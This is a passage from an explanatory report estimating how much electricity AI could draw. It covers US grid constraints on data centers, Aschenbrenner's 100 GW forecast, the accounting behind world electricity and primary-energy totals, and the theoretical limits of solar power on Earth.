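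In the model used by Johnson and colleagues, existing coal and gas plants generate most of the electricity for the other 8,700 hours of the year if nobody builds new plants. With 75 GW of new load, wholesale electricity prices are then 4% higher than if companies could build new plants. With 150 GW, they are 28% higher.

### Where developers want to build

These estimates assume that data centers are built where the grid has the most spare capacity. In practice, developers also look for land, water, fiber-optic cables and workers. Johnson and colleagues compared their ideal locations with EPRI's projection that data centers' peak demand will grow by 49 GW from 2024 to 2030. About 40% of that projected growth is in Texas and the South Atlantic region, which includes Virginia.

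The South Atlantic would get about 13 GW, more than three times its amount in the model's ideal placement. With no new power plants, data centers in the region would have to cut back 88 times a year, for more than 550 hours in total, and give up about 2% of their electricity. Under the ideal placement, no region would give up more than 0.1%.

Six regions cannot meet their projected data-center demand within that 0.1% limit: the South Atlantic, Texas, the Ohio Valley, the Pacific Northwest and two parts of the Midwest. Texas narrowly misses, as its data centers would give up about 0.2% of their electricity, which is within the lowest limit that Norris and colleagues used. One report that Texas has run out of room and another that it has some left could therefore be based on the same result.

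Requests for connections are much larger than any of these projections. Norris and colleagues reported in February 2025 that data centers in Ohio had confirmed 5 GW and requested 30 GW. Those requests exceed the 18 GW of room the same study found in all of PJM at 0.5% curtailment. Developers will not build everything they ask for, and EPRI's projection counts only 10% of projects at an early stage of planning. At that rate, 30 GW of requests would become 3 GW of data centers. Utilities still have to study every request, which lengthens the wait for serious projects.

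According to Latitude Media, PJM's board approved a plan that lets a data center connect sooner if it either brings its own new generation or agrees to be among the first to cut back when power is short.

### A 100 GW buildout in the United States

AI data centers drawing a steady 100 GW in the United States would use 876 TWh a year, equal to 19.8% of US generation in 2025. Their 100 GW would equal 12.9% of peak demand. The share of the peak is smaller because other customers use much more electricity at some times than at others.

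Existing power plants could generate another 876 TWh over a year. Gas and coal plants generated about 2,570 TWh in 2025, which is 43% of what they would produce if they ran all the time. The addition would raise that to 58% and require roughly a third more fuel. Norris and colleagues found that the grid could also serve about this much new load without raising peak demand if the load cut back at peak times, reducing its electricity use by 0.5%. Deciding where to put the load and connecting it quickly are harder problems.

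The United States and China differ most in how fast their grids are growing. At the 2025 rate of growth, the US grid would take about seven years to generate another 100 GW for AI, even if AI got all of the increase. China's grid would take less than two. So the argument that 100 GW of AI is out of reach within a few years is much stronger for the United States than for China, though China would also need the chips.

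Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay made the figure of 100 GW well known. He forecast that the largest single AI cluster would draw about 1 GW in 2026, 10 GW in 2028 and 100 GW in 2030, and that the 2030 cluster would need over 20% of US electricity production. A 100 GW cluster would use 876 TWh in a year, which is 20.6% of the roughly 4,250 TWh of annual production he assumed. US production has since grown, so the share is now just under 20%.

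Aschenbrenner's forecast for 2026 has held up well. Colossus 2, the largest AI data center in September 2026, is very close to 1 GW. That is weak evidence for his later forecasts, which require the largest site's power to grow tenfold every two years. A 10 GW site in 2028 would use as much power as Norris and colleagues found room for on the grid that serves most of Texas. The 93 AI data centers that the IEA tracks could need about 50 GW once complete, half of what Aschenbrenner expected one cluster to draw in 2030.

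Other projections of growth in power demand by 2030 are also below 100 GW, even for all US data centers together. EPRI projects that their peak demand will grow by 24 to 71 GW between 2024 and 2030, with a medium projection of 49 GW. The most aggressive scenario in *The AI Power Surge*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, adds 83.7 GW. A single 100 GW cluster in 2030 would need faster growth than any of these, and one company would have to get all of it.

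### Generating power on site

Data centers can avoid much of the wait for the grid by generating their own electricity. Aschenbrenner argued that natural gas made even the 100 GW cluster feasible. The Marcellus and Utica gas fields around Pennsylvania produced about 36 billion cubic feet a day, enough to generate a steady 150 GW with simple generators or 250 GW with more efficient plants. The cluster would need 40% to 67% of that gas. Because other customers already buy it, he estimated that the cluster would require about 1,200 new wells. Forty rigs could drill them in ten months if each completed three a month.

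Aschenbrenner put the cost of the power plants at about $100 billion, a tenth of his estimate for the whole cluster. Neither gas nor money would then be the main limit. He called the barriers to building in the United States "entirely self-made" and blamed climate commitments, permits and regulation. Regulation does explain many delays, but transformers were already taking two to five years to arrive when he wrote, and relaxing permit rules does not increase their supply. On-site gas plants avoid long transmission lines, but they still need turbines and much of the same electrical equipment.

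Some data centers generate their own power from gas only until their grid connection is ready. Norris and colleagues describe a service from Enchanted Rock in which gas generators supply a site at first and then become its backup. The several years of steady use before that switch weaken the objection that backup generators are too expensive to run for only a few hours a year. A data center can also be built next to an existing power plant, but it then takes electricity that the plant was selling to other customers, who need a replacement.

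Solar panels and batteries do not need turbines or fuel, but a site needs a lot of them. With a capacity factor of 25%, a site that uses a steady 1 GW needs about 4 GW of panels. If the panels produce most of their electricity in eight hours of the day, it also needs about 16 GWh of batteries. Winter days are shorter and some weeks are cloudy, so a site that cannot shut down would also need gas generators or a grid connection.

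Supplying 100 GW with solar power would take 400 GW of panels and 1,600 GWh of batteries. The United States had 151 GW of large solar farms at the end of 2025, and developers plan to add about 44 GW in 2026. At that rate, the panels alone would take nine years to install. China installed 314 GW of solar in 2025, so it could install the panels in about 15 months.

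## World electricity and world primary energy

The world's grids deliver an average of about 3.3 TW, almost three times what China uses. Writers usually take world primary energy, about 20 TW, as the next higher ceiling. Both numbers come from annual statistics, and the primary-energy total depends heavily on how statisticians count.

### Electricity generated and electricity used

The world generated 32,132 TWh of electricity in 2025, an average of 3.7 TW, and consumed 28,600 TWh, according to the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026*. The difference of about 3,500 TWh is 11% of generation and averages 400 GW, more than seven times the power that all data centers use.

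The definitions in the IEA's *Electricity information* (2026) show where this electricity goes. Power stations use some of their own output to handle fuel, pump cooling water and light their buildings, and lines and transformers lose more as heat on the way to customers. Part of the difference is double counting. A pumped-storage plant uses electricity to pump water uphill, then generates electricity by letting the water run back down through turbines. The IEA counts this output as generation even though other power stations had already generated the electricity for the pumps, so it subtracts the pumps' electricity when calculating consumption.

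Data centers' electricity use should normally be compared with world consumption rather than generation, because estimates of it cover what arrives at the site. In 2025, data centers used 1.7% of the electricity consumed worldwide, which was equal to 1.5% of generation. At the world's average ratio of generation to consumption, supplying data centers with 55 GW takes about 62 GW of generation, though large sites probably need less because they connect to high-voltage lines.

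Installed capacity is much larger than either figure. Together, the United States and China had about 5.2 TW of capacity at the end of 2025, which produced an average of about 1.7 TW. American plants averaged 40% of capacity and Chinese plants 30%. If the rest of the world falls between those two percentages, world capacity is 9 to 12 TW. Using capacity as AI's ceiling would overstate the available electricity by about a factor of three.

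The gap between generating capacity and average output is widening because most new capacity is solar. The world added a record 800 GW of renewable capacity in 2025, but average renewable generation rose by only 98 GW, partly because many of the new plants ran for just part of the year and some regions had little rain or wind. In a full year with normal weather, the new capacity would probably still average only about 150 GW.

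### How fast the electricity total grows

World electricity consumption grew 3% in 2025, adding about 800 TWh. The IEA forecasts growth of 3.6% in 2026 and 3.8% in 2027, which would bring the total to 30,700 TWh, an average of 3.5 TW. The IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030* forecasts average growth of 3.6% a year from 2026 to 2030. At that rate the world would use about 34,100 TWh in 2030, an average of 3.9 TW.

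The increase from 2025 to 2030 would then be about 5,500 TWh, or 630 GW on average. Data centers would account for about 8% of it if they reach the 950 TWh in the IEA's Base Case. Their share of growth was about the same in 2025, when they added 70 of the 800 TWh, according to the IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*. Buildings, including data centers, accounted for nearly 45% of that year's increase, and transport for over 10%. China accounted for 58% of the increase, and the IEA expects it to provide close to half of the growth through 2030.

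Weather affects these totals about as much as AI does. Consumption grew 4.4% in 2024, when heat waves increased air conditioning use, and slowed in 2025, largely because India and Southeast Asia had a milder year. The difference in growth between the two years was about 400 TWh, roughly 80% of what all data centers use.

### Why no buyer could have all of it

The world has no single electricity grid. Neighboring countries trade electricity, but nobody sends large amounts of it across an ocean, so prices in distant markets can move separately. After the war in the Middle East disrupted shipments of liquefied natural gas, average wholesale electricity prices in the European Union and Japan were more than 30% higher in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. They barely changed in the United States and rose by less than 10% in India.

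The lack of a world grid matters less for AI than for most industries. Sending data across oceans costs little, so a company can put computers on twenty grids without moving electricity between them. The lack of a world grid limits the size of a single cluster much more than it limits AI as a whole.

Grid connections are a more general problem. The IEA counts more than 2,500 GW of projects waiting to connect to grids worldwide, including solar farms, batteries and data centers. It estimates that 1,200 to 1,600 GW of the more advanced projects could connect if grid operators used their existing systems better. More than half of that would come from agreements that let the grid limit a project's access at busy times, the kind Norris and colleagues studied for data centers in the United States. These figures are nameplate capacity and combine plants that supply electricity with sites that consume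 it, so they can't be compared directly with the 3.3 TW average.

As on any national grid, the biggest obstacle is that other people already use the electricity. To get all 3.3 TW, AI companies would have to outbid every household, hospital, railway and steelworks. A tenth of the total, 330 GW, is six times what all data centers use now and about twenty times what AI-focused sites used in 2025. AI companies might afford that, since computing earns far more per kilowatt-hour than most uses of electricity. But household electricity prices in many countries have risen faster than incomes since 2019, and governments would probably step in long before AI companies had bought most of the supply.

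### Two totals for primary energy

The IEA puts the world's primary energy for 2025 at 655 exajoules, an average of 20.8 TW. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026), which BP used to publish, puts it at 600 exajoules, or 19.0 TW. The two estimates differ by 1.7 TW, more than thirty times the electricity that data centers use.

| Source of energy, 2025 | IEA (exajoules) | Energy Institute (exajoules) |
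|---|---|---|
| Oil | 194 | 201 |
| Coal | 179 | 166 |
| Natural gas | 149 | 151 |
| Nuclear | 31 | 31 |
| Renewables, including hydropower | 101 | 52 |
| Total | 655 | 600 |

Almost the entire gap is in renewables. The Energy Institute counts only commercially traded fuels and modern renewables that generate electricity. The IEA also counts the wood, charcoal and crop waste that households gather and burn for cooking and heating. The differences for coal and oil have opposite signs, partly because the Energy Institute counts liquid fuel made from coal as oil.

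The choice of total also changes the share of fossil fuels, which is 86% in the Energy Institute's figures and 80% in the IEA's. The smaller total is enough for an argument about how much energy AI could have, because the larger one adds villagers' firewood, which data centers are unlikely to use.

The two organizations also report different growth for 2025, 1.7% from the Energy Institute and 1.3% from the IEA. Most of the difference arises because the Energy Institute adjusts its growth rate for the extra day in 2024, a leap year. Without that adjustment, its total grew 1.4%.

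### Counting nuclear, wind, water and solar power

Statisticians calculate coal's primary energy by multiplying the tonnes burned by the heat each tonne gives off. A wind farm burns nothing, so they need a rule for how much primary energy its electricity represents, and there are two common rules.

Under the substitution method, statisticians estimate how much fuel a fossil-fuel power station would have burned to generate the same amount of electricity. Under the physical energy content method, they count energy in the first form that people could sell. For a wind farm, dam or solar panel, that form is electricity, so 1 TWh of electricity counts as 1 TWh of primary energy. For a nuclear reactor, it is heat. Statisticians assume that a reactor turns 33% of its heat into electricity, so 1 TWh of electricity counts as about 3 TWh of primary energy.

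The website Our World in Data compares the two methods for plants that each generate 100 TWh of electricity.

| Plant generating 100 TWh | Primary energy, substitution | Primary energy, physical energy content |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 300 TWh | 300 TWh |
| Nuclear | 250 TWh | 300 TWh |
| Solar | 250 TWh | 100 TWh |

Suppose a country has one of each plant. It uses 300 TWh of electricity, and its primary energy is 800 TWh by substitution or 700 TWh by physical energy content. It then replaces the coal plant with a second solar plant of the same output, so it still uses 300 TWh of electricity. Its primary energy falls 6%, to 750 TWh, by substitution, or 29%, to 500 TWh, by physical energy content.

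The physical method oddly counts equal amounts of electricity as different amounts of primary energy, depending on the source. The Energy Institute assumes that geothermal plants turn 10% of their heat into electricity, so 100 TWh of geothermal electricity counts as 1,000 TWh of primary energy, ten times as much as the same electricity from solar panels. Electricity from a solar plant that uses mirrors to heat a fluid counts for three times as much as the same amount from panels.

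The Energy Institute and the IEA both now use the physical method. The Energy Institute switched to it in 2025 after years of using substitution. The IEA's numbers also fit the method. Its 31 exajoules of nuclear energy are three times the electricity that reactors generated. Solar output rose by 600 TWh in 2025, which is 2.2 exajoules with no allowance for conversion losses. That is 27% of the 8 exajoules by which the IEA says all energy use grew, the same share its report gives for solar.

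Substitution therefore explains many older figures, but not why the current totals differ. Applying it to 2025, at 40% efficiency, would add about 48 exajoules to either total. The Energy Institute's total would become about 650 exajoules, nearly the same as the IEA's present figure but for a different reason. The IEA's would become about 700 exajoules, or 22 TW. Sharma's 620 exajoules for 2024 is between the two organizations' current totals for that year, 592 and 646, and probably comes from older data that used substitution. Gurses's 600 exajoules for 2025 matches the Energy Institute's total.

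Statisticians could also count the sunlight that strikes the panels, though neither organization does. Clamons estimates in *The Sunlight Budget of Earth* that solar panels with 20% efficiency would have to absorb about 18 TW of sunlight to meet the world's electricity demand. Counted this way, generating the world's electricity with solar panels would alone take almost as much primary energy as humanity uses today for everything.

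### How much electricity the fuel could make

The world's 20 TW of primary energy could not supply data centers with 20 TW of electricity. Most of it is the heat content of the coal, oil and gas that people use each year, and power stations turn less than half of the heat from these fuels into electricity. Some of the oil and gas is also made into plastics and road bitumen instead of being burned.

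The table below estimates how much electricity the world could generate if all of its 2025 energy supply went to power stations. It uses the Energy Institute's totals and assumes that coal and oil plants are 40% efficient and gas plants 50%. The gas assumption is between the 35% and 59% that Aschenbrenner's figures imply for simple and efficient gas plants.

| Source | Primary energy (exajoules) | Share turned into electricity | Average electricity |
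|---|---|---|---|
| Oil | 201 | 40% | 2.5 TW |
| Natural gas | 151 | 50% | 2.4 TW |
| Coal | 166 | 40% | 2.1 TW |
| Hydropower, wind and solar | 36 | 100% | 1.1 TW |
| Nuclear | 31 | 33% | 0.3 TW |
| Biofuels, biomass and other | 16 | 33% | 0.2 TW |
| Total | 600 | 46% | about 8.7 TW |

World primary energy use is about six times world electricity use, but burning all of it in power stations would generate only about 2.4 times as much electricity as they generate now. The total would be about 7 TW if coal and oil plants were only 33% efficient and gas plants 35%, and about 9 TW with the most efficient gas plants.

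Getting even that much would mean shutting down most of the economy. At the efficiencies in the table, power stations use about 30% of the world's fossil fuels. They use nearly 60% of the coal but only about 3% of the oil, so about half of the extra electricity would have to come from oil that now fuels cars, trucks, ships and planes. The world would also need at least 5 TW of new plants running continuously, equal to about half of today's total capacity.

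Wind, hydropower and solar avoid the conversion problem because their primary energy is already electricity. They supply 6% of primary energy in the Energy Institute's figures but generate about 31% of the world's electricity. Their share of electricity is the one that matters for AI.

### What electric cars and heat pumps do to the totals

Electric cars and heat pumps use much less energy than petrol cars and boilers to do the same job. Ember, an energy think tank that works on the *Statistical Review*, says in its foreword that an electric vehicle needs less than a third of the energy of one with a combustion engine. Replacing a car that burns 100 units of petrol would therefore take at most 33 units of electricity. If the electricity comes from solar panels, primary energy falls from 100 units to 33. If it comes from a coal plant with an efficiency of 40%, primary energy falls only to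 83, and at 33% efficiency it does not fall.

Heat pumps work differently but have a similar effect. They use electricity to move heat into a building from the air or ground outside, so they can deliver more energy as heat than they consume as electricity. To supply a house with 100 units of heat, a gas boiler with an efficiency of 90% burns 111 units of gas. A heat pump that delivers three units of heat for each unit of electricity needs 33 units of electricity, and a gas plant at 50% efficiency would burn 67 units of gas to generate it, 40% less than the boiler.

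These changes move the two ceilings in opposite directions. Suppose electric vehicles powered by solar and wind replaced 100 exajoules of oil a year, about half of all the oil people use, with no reduction in travel. World electricity use would rise by about a third, to 4.3 TW, while primary energy use would fall by 67 exajoules, or 11%.

The IEA estimates that the solar, wind and nuclear power, electric cars and heat pumps added since 2019 cut fossil fuel use in 2025 by more than 35 exajoules, about 7%. Electric cars accounted for only about 2 exajoules of that, all of it oil, and power stations burned some extra coal and gas to charge them.

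How far primary energy could fall depends on how much of it people waste now. The climate news site Carbon Brief estimates in *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source* that combustion wastes roughly two-thirds of the energy in fossil fuels. Ember applies the same fraction to the world's whole energy supply. If Ember is right, about 200 exajoules a year, or 6 TW, does useful work. If the world electrified nearly everything and generated the electricity from sunlight and wind, it might need roughly 6 or 7 TW to maintain its current standard of living, less than half the primary energy it uses now. Some uses, such as long flights, would be hard to electrify.

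### What each total means in an argument

According to the *Statistical Review*, the world's energy use has grown sixfold in 75 years, which implies that it was about 3.2 TW at the start of that period. A power ceiling for a new industry equal to all of humanity's energy use in the early 1950s would therefore have been slightly below the world's electricity use today.

World electricity is the more useful of the two totals for arguments about AI, because computers run on electricity and the figure needs no conversion. A forecast that AI will use 300 GW in 2030, for example, implies almost a tenth of today's electricity, so the forecaster should explain where that electricity will come from. But today's total of 3.3 TW is not a permanent limit on AI. At the forecast growth of 3.6% a year, world electricity use would double in about twenty years, even if AI used no more than that forecast assumes,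 so anyone who claims that AI can never pass 3.3 TW has to explain why people would stop building power plants.

Humanity uses 20 TW of primary energy, but AI could not have all of it, because power stations lose some as heat and people need energy for other things. Nor is 20 TW a permanent limit on AI, because it is only what people currently choose to extract. Electric cars and heat pumps could lower the total without leaving less electricity for AI, and new solar farms could raise it without using more fuel. The physical limit on solar power is set by the sunlight that reaches the Earth, which is thousands of times larger than 20 TW.

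## Sunlight that could be turned into electricity

The sunlight reaching Earth limits solar power to about 173,500 TW, however many panels people build. Just outside the atmosphere, a square meter facing the Sun receives 1,361 watts. Earth blocks as much sunlight as a flat disc with the same radius, 6,371 km, and an area of 127.5 million km². Multiplying the disc's area by the power per square meter gives the total. One side of the planet always faces the Sun, so the total needs no correction for night.

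The Earth's surface has four times the area of the disc that intercepts sunlight, so the sunlight arriving at the top of the atmosphere averages 340 watts per square meter over the whole planet, day and night. Climate scientists start from this figure when they calculate where the energy goes.

### From the top of the atmosphere to the ground

In 2021, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, published an energy budget for the Earth, which UCAR's *Earth's Energy Budget Diagram* reproduces. The Earth reflects 100 ± 2 watts per square meter back to space. The table multiplies rounded values by the area of the planet, or by the area of land in the last row.

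| Step | Watts per square meter | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight arrives at the top of the atmosphere | 340 | 173,000 TW |
| Clouds, air and ground reflect it to space | 100 | 51,000 TW |
| Air and ground absorb the rest | 240 | 122,000 TW |
| Air alone absorbs | 80 | 41,000 TW |
| Sunlight reaches the ground or sea | 185 | 94,000 TW |
| Ground and sea absorb | 160 | 82,000 TW |
| Sunlight reaches land | 184 | 27,000 TW |

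The surface reflects about 25 of the 185 watts per square meter that reach it, mostly from bright areas such as snow and sand. A solar panel would capture that light before it was reflected, so the full 94,000 TW reaching the surface is the right starting point for solar power. Some published totals are lower. Clean Power Research's *A fundamental look at supply side energy reserves for the planet* (2022) puts the sunlight reaching the surface at 79,000 TW, which is closer to the amount the surface absorbs.

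Clouds reflect about 24,000 TW, nearly as much sunlight as reaches all the land. Without them the Earth would reflect only 53 watts per square meter. Figures for sunlight at the ground are less certain than those for the top of the atmosphere, because satellites cannot measure sunlight at the surface directly. Climate models give from 169 to 210 watts per square meter for land. An error of about 10% hardly matters for a ceiling this high. The inclusion of Antarctica and Greenland in the land total matters more, because few people would want to build there.

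### From light to electricity

A solar cell is a thin piece of semiconductor, usually silicon. A photon, or particle of light, can free an electron in the semiconductor only if it carries a certain minimum energy, called the band gap. A photon with more energy than that still frees only one electron, and the surplus becomes heat. A material with a smaller band gap therefore uses more of the photons but loses more of their energy as heat. In 1961 William Shockley and Hans Queisser calculated the efficiency limit that results from this trade-off. Even with the best band gap, a cell with one junction, the boundary that drives freed electrons into a circuit, can convert at most about a third of the energy in ordinary sunlight.

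Engineers can beat this limit by stacking several junctions with different band gaps, so that each layer absorbs the photons it converts most efficiently. The researcher Carl Shulman collected the figures in a 2020 post on his blog, Reflective Disequilibrium. The theoretical maximum is 37% for one junction, 50% for two, 56% for three and 72% for 36, and it approaches 86.8% as junctions are added without limit. These figures assume that lenses or mirrors concentrate the light, which is why the single-junction figure is above a third. The best laboratory cell in 2020 had six junctions and reached 39.2% in ordinary sunlight. The record under concentrated light was just over 47%, but concentration works only with direct sunlight, so it helps little under cloud.

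Commercial panels are well below these records. They converted 13% to 17% of the light in the late 1990s, according to the IPCC's *Solar Energy*, a section of its 2001 report, and passed 20% by 2020. Going from 20% to the theoretical limit, which no future solar cell can exceed, would raise output by a little over a factor of four.

Manufacturers measure efficiency in a laboratory at 25°C, and panels on a hot, dusty roof are less efficient. *Global available solar energy with physical constraints* (Dupont, Koppelaar and Jeanmart, 2019) uses a performance ratio of 81%, based on tens of thousands of working systems, and assumes that panels lose 0.5% of their output each year. With both losses, a panel rated at 17% efficiency averages 13% over 25 years, and one rated at 24% averages about 18%.

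The average of 184 watts per square meter already accounts for night and weather, so multiplying it by a capacity factor would count them twice. Panels produce their rated power only briefly, when the ground receives about 1,000 watts per square meter, as it does at noon under a clear sky. Penn State's *Solar Energy Potential and Utilization* gives about 1,460 kWh a year for a 1 kW array in cloudy Pennsylvania, a capacity factor of 17%. Large farms in sunnier places, with panels that turn to follow the Sun, reach the 25% used in the section on national grids.

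Storing electricity wastes more of it. If two-thirds of a site's electricity goes through batteries that return 85% of what they take in, the site loses a tenth of its output. Storing electricity for winter is harder than storing it for the night, because a battery that saves summer electricity for December is used only once a year. AI companies can avoid some of this storage by running computers in whichever places are sunny, but then expensive chips sit idle in the others.

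Solar farms also leave most of their land uncovered. Dupont and colleagues assume that panels cover 20% of a site, close to the 19.5% average that the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory found at 32 large plants. The rest is roads, equipment and gaps that keep the rows from shading each other.

### Panels on 1% of the land

One percent of the Earth's land is 1.49 million km², slightly smaller than Mongolia. Developers would choose fairly sunny places, so the example below assumes an average of 200 watts of sunlight per square meter.

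| Step | Average power |
|---|---|
| Sunlight on 1% of the land | 300 TW |
| Panels with 20% efficiency cover all of it | 60 TW |
| The panels achieve 81% of their rated performance | 48 TW |
| The panels cover a fifth of the site | 10 TW |
| Batteries lose a tenth of the output | 9 TW |

The 60 TW in the second row is three times the world's primary energy use. The 9 TW in the last row is less than half of primary energy use but almost three times world electricity use. It is also about as much electricity as the world would get by burning its entire present fuel supply in power stations.

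With today's technology, a fair range for the solar power available from 1% of the land is 9 TW to a little over 40 TW. Most of the difference comes from the spacing between panels. Land is cheap compared with panels, so developers space the rows to get the most from each panel. If land were expensive, they could lay panels flat and almost touching, which would catch nearly all the light on the site but produce less electricity per panel.

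### Why published estimates differ so much

*Can renewable energy power the future* (2016), a paper from Monash University, found that published estimates of the world's renewable energy vary a hundredfold. The spread is wider for solar power alone. Dupont and colleagues list earlier results, including those of Hoogwijk (2004), the Global Energy Assessment (2012), De Castro and colleagues (2013) and Jacobson and colleagues (2017). The World Energy Assessment, a 2000 United Nations report, gave a range that the IPCC reprinted in 2001. The Swiss institute Empa estimated all renewable sources together, starting from what the natural world needs.

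| Estimate | Average power | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| De Castro and colleagues | 2–4 TW | electricity |
| Dupont and colleagues | 35 TW | electricity, less the energy spent on the plants |
| Hoogwijk | 41 TW | electricity from large solar farms |
| Empa | about 70 TW | all renewables, as electricity |
| Clean Power Research | about 230 TW | electricity |
| World Energy Assessment | 50–1,580 TW | sunlight on the chosen land |
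| Jacobson and colleagues | 1,300 TW | electricity from large solar farms |
| Global Energy Assessment | 190–8,900 TW | listed as electricity, but the top cannot be |

The largest source of confusion is whether an estimate counts sunlight or electricity. The World Energy Assessment's range of 1,575 to 49,837 exajoules a year is the sunlight falling on 1% to 10% of the world's unused land. Its low case for North America assumes 59,400 km² of unused land, a clear-sky average of 220 watts per square meter and skies that are clear 44% of the time. Multiplying these gives 181 exajoules a year, exactly the figure in the table, so the estimate includes no deduction for panel efficiency. The IPCC nevertheless compared the range directly with energy use and concluded that even the lowest estimate was about four times what the world consumed.

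Converting the range to electricity changes that conclusion. *An assessment of IPCC Working Group III findings in Climate Change 2001* calculates that one exajoule a year of solar electricity needs 1,905 to 3,333 km² of land. The 393,000 km² in the low case would produce 4 to 7 TW, at most half of the 13.5 TW of primary energy people used at the time. Ten times as much land would produce 37 to 65 TW.

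The top of the Global Energy Assessment's range, 8,900 TW, has a similar problem. Panels with 25% efficiency covering all land, including Antarctica, would produce about 6,900 TW. The higher figure must include either sunlight before its conversion to electricity or something other than panels on land.

Estimates that count electricity differ mainly in how much land they allow for solar farms. Dupont and colleagues divide the world into cells of about 100 km² and allow solar farms on 10% of grassland, cropland, shrubland and barren land, 5% of land with mixed vegetation, and none in forests, cities or protected areas. Excluding steep slopes leaves 5.4 million km² for solar farms, or 3.6% of the world's land, and the panels would cover about 0.7% of the world's land. Generating the 1,300 TW estimated by Jacobson and colleagues at 40 watts per square meter of panel would take 33 million km²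 of panels, more than the area of Africa.

Dupont and colleagues also subtract the energy it takes to build, run and dismantle the plants. They express this input through the energy return on investment (EROI), which is the energy a plant produces over its life divided by the input. In Seville, 1 GW of panels with 24% efficiency would produce about 127 petajoules (thousandths of an exajoule) of electricity in 25 years. Making, maintaining and removing them would take about 16 petajoules, so the EROI is about 8.

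Almost all of the 35 TW has an EROI of at least 5, three-quarters has at least 7.5, and only 15% has at least 9. Dupont and colleagues warn that an economy that uses more of its energy to get energy has less left for everything else. They say they chose the thresholds arbitrarily and that nobody knows the minimum EROI a society needs. Published guesses range from 3, enough to run transport on oil, to 15, enough to support arts and leisure.

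The 15% depends on an accounting choice. Dupont and colleagues count each unit of electricity used to make panels as 2.24 units of energy, to cover the fuel burned to generate it, but count each unit the panels produce as one. This is reasonable while factories run mostly on fossil fuel. If factories ran on solar electricity, the energy counted as going into panels would fall by about 20%, which would raise an EROI of 7.5 to slightly above 9. For 24% panels alone, the power available at an EROI of 9 or more would rise from 6 TW to at least 26 TW. Including batteries, which the study leaves out, would lower the figure.

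Claims that solar power could meet demand "so many times over" can also be confusing because demand has more than one meaning. Clean Power Research says that the same panels could supply today's primary energy more than 12 times over, or 27 times over if the world ran entirely on electricity. Empa's 70 TW is "about ten times" demand only if demand is about 7 TW, which is plausible for a fully electric world, but it is 3.5 times the 20 TW of primary energy. The think tank Carbon Tracker claims in *Key Resources* that solar and wind could meet demand 100 times over, which might mean 700 TW or 2,000 TW, depending on the definition.

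*Can renewable energy power the future* argues that renewable energy probably cannot meet even present energy use, because ecosystems need protection and storage is costly. Panels on 1% of the land could produce more electricity than a fully electric world would need for its present standard of living, so any shortfall would have to come from people's unwillingness to give up that much land or from the cost of storage.

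The land needed for electricity alone is smaller still. In an atlas described by RenewEconomy, the conservation group WWF found that each of seven regions could meet its projected 2050 electricity demand with solar panels on less than 1% of its land. The atlas did not include the demand that AI might add.

### Shulman's thousandfold increase

Shulman estimates the most energy a civilization on Earth could ever collect, without considering how much land people would accept losing. He finds that panels over most of the planet, including floating platforms at sea, could supply more than a thousand times the energy people use now and more than a hundred times the energy all living things produce. He assumes systems that convert at least 30% of the light into electricity and chemical fuel, with cells better than any laboratory had made by 2020.

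The table tests the factor against the sunlight that reaches the surface. The multiples are of 20 TW, today's primary energy use.

| Area under panels | 20% efficiency | 30% efficiency | 39% efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| All land and sea | 19,000 TW (940 times) | 28,000 TW (1,400 times) | 37,000 TW (1,800 times) |
| All land | 5,500 TW (270 times) | 8,200 TW (410 times) | 10,700 TW (530 times) |

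A thousandfold increase is therefore possible, but only if panels cover most of the sea. At 30% efficiency, they would have to cover about 70% of the planet. Covering only the land with the best laboratory cells of 2020 would give about half of Shulman's factor. The comparison with living things holds easily, since 20,000 TW would be over 800 times the roughly 24 TW that, by Clamons's figures, plants and plankton store in new growth.

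Shulman's estimate of the usable sunlight is too cautious. He says clouds, the atmosphere and the planet's shape cut the power by about a factor of four, but the energy budget shows a cut of less than two, because the 173,000 TW already allows for the planet's shape. He is more optimistic about the equipment. A 2011 study he cites found that commercial panels driving electrolysis, which splits water into hydrogen and oxygen, stored only 10% to 11% of the sunlight as fuel. Systems like that covering the whole planet would supply about 500 times present energy use.

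Solar power has become at least 20% cheaper each time the total number of panels produced has doubled. At that rate, Shulman calculates, 5,000 times as much solar power would cut the price by a factor of about 15, or 75 if each doubling cut it by 30%. Those savings could pay for platforms at sea, though waves and distance would make them more expensive than the floating panels now on reservoirs. He says such "absurdly large" production would only make sense after a vast expansion of the economy, perhaps from AI and robots.

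Nachtrieb and Smith set their limit for solar energy at the full 173,000 TW, which assumes that panels convert all the light and that the atmosphere blocks none of it. Even Shulman's future panels would produce only about a sixth of that.

### What else uses the light

Plants, plankton and solar panels absorb very little of the sunlight that reaches the Earth's surface. According to Clamons, wild land plants absorb about 120 TW and ocean plankton about the same. Crops, timber and grazing land absorb about 22 TW, and today's solar panels 1.2 TW. Clamons gives the total, 263 TW, as 0.5% of the light that the surface absorbs. But this calculation subtracts reflected light twice, because its starting figure of 122,400 TW already excludes it. Measured against the 82,000 TW in the energy budget, the share is about 0.3%.

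Plants need land as well as light, so subtracting only 263 TW from Shulman's ceiling, which would barely change it, is not enough. A wheat field receives far more light than the wheat absorbs, but covering the whole field with panels would still end the harvest. In the land map that Dupont and colleagues use, forests, crops, shrubs and mixed vegetation occupy about two-thirds of the area that is not water. Another 37 million km² is grassland, sparse vegetation and barren ground. Covering all of it with panels would produce about 1,500 TW, or 75 times present energy use, but would destroy the world's natural grasslands.

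Solar panels can share some land with other uses. Clamons points out that roofs, roads and car parks are already spoiled for wildlife, and that farmers can put panels above the many crops that grow better in partial shade. Dupont and colleagues estimate that panels on every suitable roof could supply 1.8 TW, which is more than half of the world's electricity but only a small part of a planetary ceiling.

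About 40,000 TW of sunlight, half of what the surface absorbs and much more than plants use, evaporates water that later falls as rain. Most of that water comes from the oceans. Floating panels over most of the sea would divert much of this energy into electricity, which would turn into heat wherever people used it. Rainfall would change everywhere, and the dark panels would also alter how much heat the planet absorbs.

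Empa's ceiling is much closer to present power use. Its researchers concluded that the Earth system and food production need 99.96% of the energy that arrives from space, leaving 0.04%, or 70 TW. This is about 400 times less than Shulman's systems could collect over the whole planet. Empa and Shulman agree on the physics but differ on how much of the living world people would give up, so anyone who uses the sunlight ceiling in an argument should state how much of the Earth they assume is covered by panels.

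### Energy sources that sunlight does not limit

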